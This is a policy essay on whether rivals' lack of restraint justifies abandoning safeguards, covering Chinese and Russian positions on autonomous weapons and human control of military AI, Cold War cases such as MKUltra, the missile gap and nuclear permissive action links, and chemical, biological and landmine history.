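China says it wants to ban some autonomous weapons, but its definition covers very few. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, published by the Lieber Institute, a centre on the law of war at West Point, lists the five features a weapon must have to be banned under a 2022 Chinese proposal. It would have to be lethal, operate with no possibility of human intervention, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately and evolve in ways nobody controls.

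A weapon must have all five features to fall under China's ban, so the ban seems to cover few, if any, weapons that an army would want. For example, a drone that hunts soldiers by itself would be allowed if its operator could call it back, though it would still need "appropriate" human involvement, a standard about as vague as the Pentagon's.

In the same 2022 paper, China asked states to balance legitimate defence against humanitarian concerns. In October 2025, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported negotiating a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature", which commits China to nothing until it decides that they are. In Seoul in September 2024, China declined to endorse a non-binding blueprint for responsible military AI that about 60 countries, including the United States, supported.

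### The nuclear statement of November 2024

China has gone further on nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had jointly said so.

China had been reluctant to make this commitment. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024), published four months earlier, explained that the United States had already made it publicly in 2022, both alone and with Britain and France, so China would be making a promise without getting a new one in return. China's eventual agreement is mild evidence that its leaders accept the principle, or at least that they saw little disadvantage in agreeing.

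The statement has no way to check compliance. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either country could still let AI analyse radar warnings or recommend a response. A year later, a commentary in Breaking Defense (2025) was still urging Trump and Xi to have their governments work out how to implement and verify it.

Trump and Xi appear to have extended the principle when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a person involved. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how this would work. Bessent's wording would allow a general to order an attack and let software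 choose every target. Still, he presented the agreement as one of the trip's main achievements, less than six months after NSPM-11, so he evidently thinks a Chinese promise about human control is worth having.

### What the PLA is trying to buy

The PLA's purchase requests show what it wants better than its newspaper does. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) studied more than 9,000 public requests for AI-related products that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. Many asked for software to help commanders follow events, choose targets and coordinate weapons. The PLA often wanted results within three to six months, which suggests that it is experimenting quickly.

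One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. If a single operator took ten seconds to approve each aircraft's target, the last aircraft would wait over 13 minutes. That delay would put pressure on the PLA to let the aircraft select targets without human approval. But the published description doesn't specify how many operators there would be or whether the aircraft would carry weapons.

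Some officers openly favour more automation. In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that a major general who runs one of the PLA's engineering universities had called in a journal for AI to automate decisions in real time. Other Chinese military researchers proposed in the same journal that algorithms should help commanders process information and draw up plans. Only the first proposal seems to depart from the newspaper's line, so the PLA may not have settled the question.

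Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems and left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later studies. Their evidence excludes classified documents and does not show which products the PLA adopted. It establishes that the PLA, like the Pentagon, wants faster decisions, but not that the PLA has given up human control to get them.

### Why an authoritarian army might keep machines on a short leash

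Robert Work predicted that distrustful authoritarian governments would automate warfare, and China's purges fit that prediction. According to Lim, five of the six officers Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 are gone. Probasco and colleagues argue that the PLA wants decision software partly because it doubts its officers' judgement.

But a ruler who distrusts his officers also has reasons to distrust autonomous weapons. If a few officers can launch a drone swarm that needs no pilots, they need fewer accomplices for a coup. If an enemy hacks the swarm, or it attacks the wrong ship in the South China Sea, the ruler may end up in a war he did not choose. To keep control, Xi could therefore want software that gives headquarters more information and still forbid weapons to act without orders from above. This is an inference from his interests, and these risks would matter less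 to him in a war he was already losing.

The purges may also make the software less trustworthy. Lim argues that frightened officers exaggerate how ready their units are, and that AI that relies on their reports will repeat the exaggerations. New disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results", so the leadership knows about the false reporting. The problem is smaller for systems that use cameras or sonar, so commanders have more reason to doubt an AI planner than a drone that recognises tanks.

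### Russia

Russia is a stronger case for premise 1, at least for rules on human control. The main evidence is Ukrainian intelligence's claim that Russia's V2U attack drone can work without an operator. In December 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. Russian diplomats maintain that existing law is sufficient. Russia's defence ministry has published principles that keep people responsible for weapons that use AI, but they are too general to tell whether using the V2U breaks them.

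Wreckage can show that a drone carried a computer and target-recognition software, but usually not whether an operator had picked the target before launch. The same problem arose in March 2022, when photographs from Kyiv showed a crashed Russian KUB drone. Its manufacturer had advertised AI that could identify targets, and news reports speculated about autonomous attacks, but nobody established that the drone had chosen a target by itself. Ukraine also has an interest in emphasising the threat, although its soldiers have more direct experience of Russian drones than anyone else.

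### What the public evidence supports

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| China has binding rules on public AI services, many of them political | Known |
| Leading Chinese models have weaker safeguards than American ones against misuse in biology | Known for the versions CAISI tested |
| China's leader has endorsed human control over nuclear use | Known, but nobody outside can check compliance |
| The PLA wants AI to speed up command decisions | Inferred from its purchases and journals, with high confidence |
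| Russia has used drones that choose their own targets | Inferred from Ukrainian reports, with moderate confidence |
| Xi wants tight central control over autonomous weapons | Inferred from his interests, with low confidence |
| The PLA lets weapons attack people without an operator's approval | Only asserted |
| Competitors in general have little regard for human oversight | Only asserted |

Better intelligence could provide evidence for some of the claims that are now only asserted. In NSPM-11, the White House told the director of national intelligence to prioritise studying threatening foreign uses of AI and the policies behind them. Analysts might find a secret Chinese rule on who may authorise an attack, or orders to ignore such a rule. The government could publish the conclusion without revealing its sources, as it did with Russia's plans before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. But such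 conclusions can be wrong, and American officials sometimes badly misjudged what the Soviet Union was doing in secret during the Cold War.

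## Cold War precedents: covert methods, the missile gap and nuclear locks

American officials often made versions of the adversary argument about the Soviet Union, and enough of their papers are now public to compare what they believed with what was true. Three especially well-documented cases are the CIA's secret drug experiments, the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961, and the coded locks on nuclear weapons. For each case, this section covers what officials claimed about the Soviet Union, whether they were right, which restraint they dropped or resisted, and what followed.

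Three cases can't show how often the argument fails. Senators investigated the drug experiments because they had become a scandal, and historians still study the missile gap because the error was so large. People seldom hold an inquiry into a correct warning that led to sensible precautions. The cases are more useful for showing how particular mistakes happened and what would have exposed them sooner.

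### The Doolittle report

In July 1954 President Eisenhower asked James Doolittle, the general who had led the 1942 bombing raid on Tokyo, to review the CIA's covert operations. Doolittle and three colleagues delivered their *Report on the Covert Activities of the Central Intelligence Agency* at the end of September. It described an enemy who sought world domination by any means. "There are no rules in such a game," they wrote. They argued that Americans would have to reconsider their ideas of fair play and build a covert service that was, if necessary, "more ruthless" than the enemy's. They called this philosophy "fundamentally repugnant" but thought the public might have to learn to support it.

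The panel made the adversary argument without explaining which norms the CIA should abandon or what it would gain by abandoning them. Censors have removed some passages, but the public recommendations mostly concern hiring, training, security checks and budgets.

The panel also reported that sending agents across Soviet borders had produced "negligible" information, and that the money spent and lives lost were prohibitive. It suggested putting more effort into defectors, intercepted communications and high-altitude photography. This was good advice, and most of it could be followed without being more ruthless than the Soviet secret police.

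### MKUltra and the fear of brainwashing

The CIA's director had approved the agency's most notorious programme, MKUltra, almost a year and a half before the report, but the reasoning behind it was similar. Communist governments had obtained strange public confessions from prisoners such as the Hungarian cardinal József Mindszenty, and during the Korean War captured American airmen falsely confessed to waging germ warfare. Many people in Washington suspected that communist scientists had learned to control minds.

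The best account of the CIA's response is in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977). This hearing record reprints the findings of an earlier Senate inquiry, the Church Committee. In January 1952 the head of the CIA's medical staff saw "ample evidence" that communists were using drugs, physical duress, electric shock and possibly hypnosis. The agency had also heard that the Soviet Union had tried to buy the world's supply of LSD, and one officer recalled in 1975 that "we were literally terrified."

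In April 1953 Richard Helms, who later ran the CIA, proposed MKUltra, a secretly funded programme of research into controlling people's behaviour with chemical and biological materials. Apart from its "offensive potential", he wrote, the work would help the country defend itself against "a foe who might not be as restrained". He presented the foe's lack of restraint only as a possibility.

The CIA commissioned two Cornell doctors, Lawrence Hinkle and Harold Wolff, to study communist interrogation methods. They finished in April 1956 and concluded that the interrogators relied on traditional police techniques, according to Bryn Mawr College's *Intelligence & Warfare*. The version published that August, *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the State"* (Hinkle and Wolff, 1956), describes isolation, lack of sleep, cold, hunger, forced standing and endless questioning, with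 relief for prisoners who cooperated. Hinkle and Wolff found no evidence that drugs or hypnosis played an important part. Wolff had little reason to play down the threat, since he led a society through which the CIA secretly funded research on behaviour.

Other researchers reached similar conclusions. The CIA's *Brainwashing from a Psychological Viewpoint* (1956) called "brainwashing" an unfortunate term and discouraged its uncritical use. The psychologist Edgar Schein, who interviewed prisoners returning from Korea, concluded in *Coercive Persuasion* that what they had been through was in fact intensive indoctrination. John Gittinger, a former CIA employee, told the senators in 1977 that by about 1962 he was satisfied that no esoteric method of brainwashing existed.

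The communists were therefore as cruel as the CIA believed, but not as scientifically advanced, which affects what the right response would have been. An army can prepare its airmen for isolation and sleeplessness, but giving LSD to strangers in New York doesn't help with that.

The main restraint the CIA dropped was the need for consent. Files discovered in 1977 covered 149 MKUltra subprojects on behaviour, drugs and related matters. Six involved testing drugs or alcohol on people without their knowledge, and some of another 19 may have too. Undercover Bureau of Narcotics officers working on the CIA's behalf secretly gave people LSD. At a prison for drug addicts in Kentucky, researchers gave volunteers hallucinogens and rewarded them with the drugs they were addicted to.

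The CIA tested drugs on people without asking permission because someone who knows he has taken a drug may react differently from someone who doesn't. A laboratory test could therefore miss effects that would matter in an operation. But the officers watching the subjects had no scientific training and rarely saw them after the first few hours. The agency later acknowledged that these tests made little scientific sense.

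The CIA also waived its internal controls to protect the programme's secrecy. Its lawyers, auditors and inspector general could not supervise the work properly, and it kept its own medical staff out of the main testing programme. In November 1953 a CIA officer put LSD into a bottle of Cointreau at a meeting of government scientists. Frank Olson, an Army biologist who drank it, became paranoid and fell to his death from a New York hotel window about a week later. The CIA did not tell the Army that the drug had led to a death. The Army later began field tests of LSD, partly because it believed the drug had no lasting effects.

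The Church Committee attributed two deaths to the intelligence agencies' drug programmes. One was Harold Blauer's, in January 1953, after doctors working under an Army contract injected him with a mescaline derivative. The committee accepted that some controlled testing might be defensible, but found that the tests as a whole showed "a fundamental disregard for the value of human life".

By 1957 the CIA had six drugs ready for use and had given them to 33 people in six operations. It claimed that the Bureau of Narcotics had got useful results from some informers. But the value of most of this work is unknown, because Helms had the MKUltra files destroyed in 1973. According to a CIA memo on ARTICHOKE, an earlier programme, surviving records also do not show what its interrogations abroad achieved.

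The tests on unwitting people continued for seven years after Hinkle and Wolff finished their study. The finding that the Soviets had not used mind-control drugs did not rule out future use, and that possibility justified some research. Researchers could have done much of it with volunteers, and the Army alone tested LSD on more than 1,000 soldiers who had volunteered. Testing on unwitting people stopped only after a member of the inspector general's staff came across it in 1963. Helms still wanted the CIA to keep up with the enemy and to "maintain an offensive capability", an aim that did not depend on what the Soviet Union was doing.

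### The missile gap

The missile gap was a claim about Soviet strength. Nobody was arguing that the Soviets had abandoned a rule that Americans still followed, so the case is not evidence about premise 1, but it does show how estimates of a threat go wrong.

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. A few weeks later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Politicians soon warned that the Soviets would have far more ICBMs than the United States by the early 1960s, and Senator John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the issue.

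*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a study by the CIA's historians, compares a series of joint estimates by American intelligence agencies with what was learned later. The first figure comes from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Estimators at first counted missiles and later counted launchers, a better measure of how many missiles could be launched at once.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force expected around mid-1961 |
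|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles, by mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| Later analysis | 4 launchers |

The February 1960 estimate was therefore 35 to 50 times too high. Satellites did most to correct it. In August 1960 the secret Corona programme returned its first usable photographs of the Soviet Union, and by the summer of 1961 analysts had identified two ICBM sites in clearer pictures. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, also told them that the gap was a hoax. Analysts then realised that the Soviets had decided in about 1958 to build very few of their first ICBM and wait for a better one. The first was huge, needed elaborate support and used fuel that crews couldn't store in it for long.

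### How the estimates went wrong

The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, had helped create the error. He announced in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted the claim that June. His boasts were poor evidence because he wanted to look strong, but they were among the few statements anyone had about the programme.

Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes in the estimate of August 1960 and observe that they supported the American armed services' own short-term interests. The Air Force, whose bombers and missiles were competing for money, expected 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, while the Army and Navy expected 200. The actual number of launchers was 91. The Air Force also withheld its list of suspected launch sites until a committee led by one of its colonels demanded the evidence.

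Self-interest doesn't fully explain the high estimates, since the CIA had no missiles to sell and still expected the Soviets to have 400. Its analysts had good evidence about Soviet tests but almost none about deployment. Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote the estimates, drafted a note in February 1961 calling the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but thought the threat was too important to leave them out. Officials planning American forces needed a figure, and once they had one, they could easily forget how little evidence supported it.

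Analysts also decided that a lack of firm evidence of launch sites did not mean there were none. This rule is sound only when there are few sites to find. Suppose the Soviets were building 18 sites with eight launchers each, enough for the lower end of the 1960 estimate, and American spy planes had photographed a fifth of the places where the sites could be. If the sites were scattered at random, the chance of missing all 18 would be about 2 per cent (0.8¹⁸), compared with 80 per cent if there had been only one.

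The real search was less certain, because analysts could fail to recognise a site they had photographed. But in April 1960 a working group finished examining about 95 suspected locations and could confirm only the Soviet test range. Roland Inlow, one of the CIA's missile analysts, estimated that a force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers. Construction on that scale would probably have left clearer signs.

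The missile gap controversy had consequences before anyone settled it. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down Gary Powers's U-2 spy plane, which was on its way to photograph suspected launch sites, and the United States stopped flying over the Soviet Union. In March 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to speed up missile submarine construction and expand production of Minuteman, a new ICBM. He might have done so without the missile gap, since these weapons would also be harder to destroy in a surprise attack. But he made the request six months before the intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviets had at most 25 launchers. Even then, the Air Force dissented and put the number at about 50.

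### The missiles aimed at Europe

The same agencies were right about another Soviet threat. The US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces the September estimate, which confirmed earlier warnings that the Soviet Union had a large force of medium-range missiles. These missiles could hit NATO countries from Norway to Turkey, but not the United States. Analysts had identified about 50 sites with some 200 launch pads in the western Soviet Union, and estimated that the country had 250 to 300 operational launchers.

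That was about the same number as in June, but now they had much better evidence for it. They had also apparently underestimated how many of these missiles the Soviets wanted. Anyone who had responded to the ICBM error by dismissing every warning about Soviet missiles would have left Europe unprepared.

Penkovsky called the ICBM gap a hoax, but he also correctly warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many such missiles because its whole economy served the effort. By the early 1970s it had more ICBMs than the United States. Warnings that the Soviet Union would not restrain itself could also be right, as its secret germ-weapons programme later proved.

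### Locks on nuclear weapons

Soviet missiles could destroy American nuclear weapons in Europe within minutes, so American commanders there had good reason to worry about delay. This made them wary of the permissive action link (PAL), a switch inside a nuclear weapon that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. A soldier without the code shouldn't be able to set off the bomb. The earliest PALs were little more than locks, according to doc.surf's *Permissive action link*. Engineers later encrypted the settings a warhead needs to explode properly and added mechanisms that wreck it, without a nuclear explosion, if someone tampers with it.

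By 1960 the United States had deployed thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them on allied aircraft. Members of Congress who toured the bases that winter worried that an ally could seize one. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, President Kennedy wondered whether control of these weapons "actually conformed to law".

The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they gave readiness priority. A unit under attack might never receive its code, and an enemy who knew this might be more tempted to attack. Supporters of the device renamed it from "prescribed" to "permissive" action link, partly to make it sound less restrictive to the military.

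The commanders' argument depended on the speed of a Soviet attack, and they were right about that speed. Unlike Doolittle's panel, they did not need to claim that the enemy lacked the same restraint. Soviet leaders kept tight control over their warheads and in the early 1960s often stored them separately from the missiles.

Kennedy overruled them for Europe. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), his order of 6 June, also known as *NSAM 160*, committed the government to buying the devices for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. In a memo attached to the order, his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed several possible aims, each technically harder than the one before. A lock could stop a single psychotic soldier, meet the legal requirement for American control, or prevent troops from using weapons without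 permission during a tense crisis.

The military took more than a decade to install the locks. In March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* gave the work top priority. Yet when Greece and Turkey, both NATO members, came close to war in 1974, the defence secretary reportedly learned that many of the smaller weapons still had no locks. The military finished fitting them about two years later.

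No Soviet attack ever tested whether the codes would have arrived in time, so how much the locks reduced readiness is unknown. Planners could limit the loss by improving communications or sending out codes early in a crisis. Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, describes such safeguards as a trade-off between security and usability. But the locks also had a military benefit. Kennedy had stopped sending more nuclear weapons to the European allies until there were plans to install PALs, so commanders had to accept the locks before deployments could resume.

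### Was the launch code 00000000?

According to a popular story, the Air Force resented the locks so much that it set the launch code for its nuclear missiles to eight zeros. The story comes from Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who later campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons. In 2004 he wrote that the Air Force kept the zeros until 1977 because it worried more about being kept from launching in time than about an unauthorised launch.

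The House Armed Services Committee asked the military about the story after news reports revived it. The military replied that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered by citing the Air Force's own technical manual. According to a page from June 1973, the eight code switches on the panel in the underground launch centre "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions. The launch checklist included a step for turning the switch that enabled the missiles, but none for entering a code. The crew still had to turn their keys to launch.

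The official history of Strategic Air Command, which operated the missiles, confirms that this changed in 1977. The command removed the "launch enable code" from the launch centres and installed panels that worked only after the crew received an unlock code from outside, along with their orders.

The documents therefore support Blair on the main point, that before 1977 the panel did not require the crew to obtain a secret code from anyone else. It is less clear whether the zeros were themselves "the code". The manual mentions a "secure code" that the panel supplied when the crew turned the switch. If the real code was stored inside the equipment, the Air Force's denial may be literally true. In that case it was still misleading, because the crew already had everything they needed.

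The Air Force may not have defied Kennedy, although the popular story implies that it did. His order of June 1962 covered weapons in NATO commands, not missiles in the United States. The Minuteman panel also controlled the missile's launch system, while a permissive action link (PAL) is part of the weapon itself. Blair claimed only that the Air Force had violated the spirit of the order.

The command made the change in 1977 to save money. It wanted to employ fewer launch officers, who would then have to work more often, so it decided to let one member of each two-person crew sleep during a shift. That weakened the rule that two people must watch each other around nuclear weapons, and the outside code made up for it.

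Crews still need codes from outside to enable and launch the current Minuteman missile. The US Air Force's *The myth of the big red button* explains that the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command provide these codes.

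## When a rival did break the rules: gas, germ weapons and landmines

In some cases, a rival really did lack a restraint that its opponents had accepted. German troops used poison gas in 1915, the Soviet Union built germ weapons after promising not to, and Russia never gave up anti-personnel landmines. Premise 1 was true each time, so these cases are a better test of whether matching a rival helps than the missile gap, which did not exist, or Soviet mind-control drugs, which the CIA was wrong about.

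### Chlorine at Ypres and Loos

On the evening of 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres, Belgium, opened almost 6,000 cylinders and let about 150 tonnes of chlorine drift towards French and Algerian soldiers, who had no masks. In 1899 Germany had accepted a ban on projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. German officials could argue that a cylinder is not a projectile, but the 1907 Hague rules also banned poison in general.

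The soldiers who could run fled, leaving a gap several kilometres wide in the Allied line. The German command had treated the attack largely as an experiment and kept few reserves nearby, so its troops advanced about three kilometres and dug in. Allied accounts put the dead at 5,000, but most later estimates are closer to 1,000.

The next day, the British commander, Sir John French, asked London for the means to reply. One of his generals, Charles Fergusson, considered gas cowardly but wrote that if Britain could win only by "copying the enemy in his choice of weapons", it must not refuse. This is a careful version of the adversary argument because it applies only if there is no other way to win.

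The British released about 140 tonnes of chlorine at Loos, in northern France, on 25 September. General Douglas Haig was short of artillery shells and hoped gas would make up for the shortage. In the south of the battlefield, it helped his men take Loos. Further north, the wind was weak or blew the wrong way, and the gas drifted back over the British trenches. It injured more than 2,600 British soldiers, although only seven died. The British lost roughly 50,000 men in the battle, about twice as many as the Germans, and did not break through.

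Both sides kept improving their gases and their masks. In July 1917 the Germans introduced mustard gas, which burns the skin, so a mask alone could not protect soldiers from it. The British needed more than a year to field their own, but even that lead did not win Germany the war. By the usual estimates, gas injured about 1.3 million people between 1915 and 1918 and killed about 90,000, or roughly 1 per cent of the soldiers who died.

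Matching Germany's use of gas probably spared Britain a one-sided handicap, but it gave neither army a lasting lead. If the British had only issued masks, their men would have been at a disadvantage for as long as the Germans kept using gas. Once Britain used gas too, German soldiers also had to fight in masks, and the wind on the Western Front usually blew from the west, which favoured the Allies. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, a German army commander, had warned of this before Ypres.

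### Why armies left their gas in storage after 1939

In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, governments agreed not to use gas or germs in war. Many of them, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, reserved the right to reply in kind if an enemy used them first. For these countries the protocol worked as a ban on first use, and they could go on making gas.

By 1945 Germany had made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve gas far deadlier than anything the Allies had. Britain and the United States held large stocks of older gases. Yet apart from a few isolated or disputed incidents, no army used gas on a European battlefield during the Second World War.

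Fear of retaliation was probably the main reason Germany did not use gas on the battlefield in the Second World War. In May 1942 Winston Churchill publicly warned that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would use it on German cities. When Hitler asked about nerve gas in 1943, the chemist Otto Ambros told him that the Allies could probably make it too. Ambros was wrong, but his overestimate of the Allies encouraged restraint.

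Churchill wanted to consider using gas in July 1944, when German flying bombs were hitting London. His military advisers replied that it would not be decisive and would invite retaliation. Gas also had practical drawbacks. The German army depended on horses, which are hard to protect from gas, and persistent gas hinders an advancing army.

Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China, against opponents that could not retaliate with gas. Nazi Germany held back from using gas on the battlefield but murdered huge numbers of defenceless people in gas chambers. These crimes suggest that the restraint in Europe was due more to fear of retaliation than to horror of gas.

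The armies kept a narrower constraint than a total ban. They trained soldiers, issued masks and stored gas within reach, but would use it only if the other side did so first. Even holding gas in reserve caused deaths. In December 1943, in the Italian port of Bari, German aircraft sank an American ship secretly carrying mustard bombs for retaliation. The gas put more than 600 people in hospital and killed over 80 of them, along with an unknown number of townspeople.

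### Germ weapons after 1969

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, before any treaty required him to. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years and continued only defensive research. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. The Soviet Union also signed, but the convention included no inspections.

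Soviet leaders then expanded their programme, much of it within Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation founded in the early 1970s. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, who moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak. He said that one plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production. Some of his other claims are hard to check, but American officials who visited the plant in 1995 found ten 20,000-litre fermenters.

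On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. The American biologist Matthew Meselson found that explanation plausible for years, until he led a team to the city in 1992 and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone up to four kilometres downwind of the site. President Boris Yeltsin had by then admitted that the military was responsible.

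The United States suffered no identifiable military loss from its restraint. The Soviet Union never used its germ weapons against the United States or its allies, and there is no public evidence that it won a concession by having them. The United States was vulnerable to smallpox, because it had ended routine vaccination in 1972 and Alibek says the Soviet Union was producing the virus in bulk. But the remedy was a larger stock of vaccine, and American smallpox bombs would not have protected anyone from infection.

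Nuclear weapons probably made this restraint easier. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." A country with thousands of nuclear warheads loses little deterrence by destroying its anthrax, so the case is an easy test of unilateral restraint. The threat of nuclear retaliation is less convincing against a small attack disguised as a natural outbreak, because a president might not know whom to punish. Outsiders argued for 13 years over what had happened at Sverdlovsk.

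The Soviet programme had its own version of the adversary argument. Alibek believed for years that the Americans had secretly kept their weapons. He changed his mind after touring American sites in December 1991 and finding the old production buildings abandoned or put to other uses. American restraint was real, but because nobody had verified it, it did little to reassure people in the Soviet programme, who might otherwise have acted differently.

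### Five countries leave the mine ban

The Ottawa Treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on, touches or comes near them, but allows anti-vehicle mines. Russia, China and the United States never joined. Finland joined in 2012 and had destroyed its million mines by August 2015, according to Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025). Poland finished destroying a slightly larger stock in April 2016.

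On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention. They cited increased military threats to the NATO members that border Russia and Belarus, and asked for "flexibility and freedom of choice" in new weapons (Polish Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence*, 2025). Finland's parliament also voted to leave, by 157 to 18, CJME reported. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs attributed the decision to the country's defence needs after Russia's attack on Ukraine (*Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*).

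| Country | Notified the UN | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Russia was already outside the treaty when all five countries joined, so Premise 1 had been true for years and Russia's refusal to join does not explain the timing. The countries had changed their judgement of how likely a Russian invasion was and how much mines might matter in one. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a November 2026 study by the Swedish defence research agency FOI, attributes Finland's reversal mainly to new judgements about Russian strategy and tactics, based on the war in Ukraine. It also mentions political shifts in Finland and the United States, and Finland's population and economy.

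The treaty gave them a reason to hurry. A country has to give six months' notice to withdraw, and if it is in an armed conflict when the notice expires, it stays bound until the conflict ends. Delval and Rogers (2026), in *Legality and Reality*, a brief for the Estonian think tank ICDS, describe how this rule kept Ukraine from withdrawing. Ukraine instead announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, and they find its legal arguments hard to sustain.

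A government that wanted the option of using mines therefore had to leave the treaty in peacetime, even if it had no plans to buy any. Estonia was in that position. Its defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said in March 2025 that the country had no current plans to develop, stockpile or use the banned mines (Euronews, 2025).

### Would mines help stop a Russian attack?

According to The Barents Observer, the Finnish Defence Forces concluded that anti-personnel mines would slow an attacker and reduce Finnish casualties. They also noted that mines are simple to use, which suits an army of conscripts. In *Embrace Poland and the Baltic States for Embracing Anti-Personnel Mines*, Wood (2025) argues that mines would make up for a shortage of soldiers, especially in the Baltic states, and could deter an invasion by increasing the invader's losses.

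Delval and Rogers point to the fortified line that Russian forces built across more than 800 kilometres of southern Ukraine. Its dense minefields slowed Ukrainian units, forced them into positional warfare and helped blunt their 2023 counteroffensive. This evidence is uncomfortable for opponents of mines because it comes from a recent war against the same army the five countries fear.

Two specialists at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) disagree. In *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?*, Tollefsen and Evans (2025) argue that drones, sensors and precise artillery can now block an area more flexibly than mines, and that modern equipment clears minefields faster. They cite Russian and Norwegian studies of the first 1,000 days of the war in Ukraine, which offered no significant evidence that anti-personnel mines had brought a measurable advantage.

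That finding is weaker than it sounds because, as Tollefsen and Evans acknowledge, such reports rarely separate anti-personnel mines from anti-vehicle ones. Delval and Rogers's tactical discussion has the same problem. The fortified line shows that minefields can stop an army, but not how well they would have worked with only the anti-vehicle mines that Finland could have used without leaving the treaty. The usual argument for adding anti-personnel mines is that they stop enemy soldiers from clearing the anti-vehicle mines by hand.

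Mines also endanger the army that lays them. In the Vietnam War, Australian troops laid an 11-kilometre barrier minefield in Phuoc Tuy province. Vietnamese guerrillas dug up many of the mines and laid them elsewhere. Tollefsen and Evans report that mines from the field killed 55 Australian soldiers and wounded about 250 between 1967 and 1971, roughly a tenth of all Australian casualties in the war.

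Wood expects the Baltic states and Poland to limit the danger to civilians by fencing and marking minefields, and by using artillery-fired mines that destroy themselves after 4 or 48 hours. Tollefsen and Evans reply that self-destruct mechanisms fail more often in battle than in tests, so people clearing the area must treat every mine as live. An older study described in the ICRC's *Anti-personnel mines* (2025) found that even professional armies had rarely marked and mapped mines in battle as doctrine and law require.

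Tollefsen and Evans's argument about price is less persuasive. They compare a mine-laying artillery shell, which costs about $13,500 in today's money, with a $2,000 surveillance system. But Wood describes each shell as carrying 36 mines, or $375 per mine, and Finland expects to pay about €100 for each of its own. They are right, though, that a fair price would include the cost of clearing the mines after the war.

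After Finland joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, its army replaced them with modern anti-tank mines, directional fragmentation charges, night-vision equipment, drones and rocket launchers, according to Euromaidan Press' *Helsinki plans domestic landmine manufacturing*. The army still considers this equipment vital but wants anti-personnel mines as well. Premise 4 holds only if no alternative is good enough. Finnish officers can at least base their judgment on more than a decade of using the alternatives.

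### What has happened since

None of the five countries appears to have laid anti-personnel mines since leaving. In October 2026 the Finnish army announced plans to order a million from domestic manufacturers for about €100 million, with production to begin in 2028. Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the army's inspector of engineers, says in Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) that soldiers will lay no live mines in peacetime and will know where the mines are after a war. Finland wants tripwire mines fixed to trees and pressure mines laid on or under the ground, which are easier to map than mines fired from artillery.

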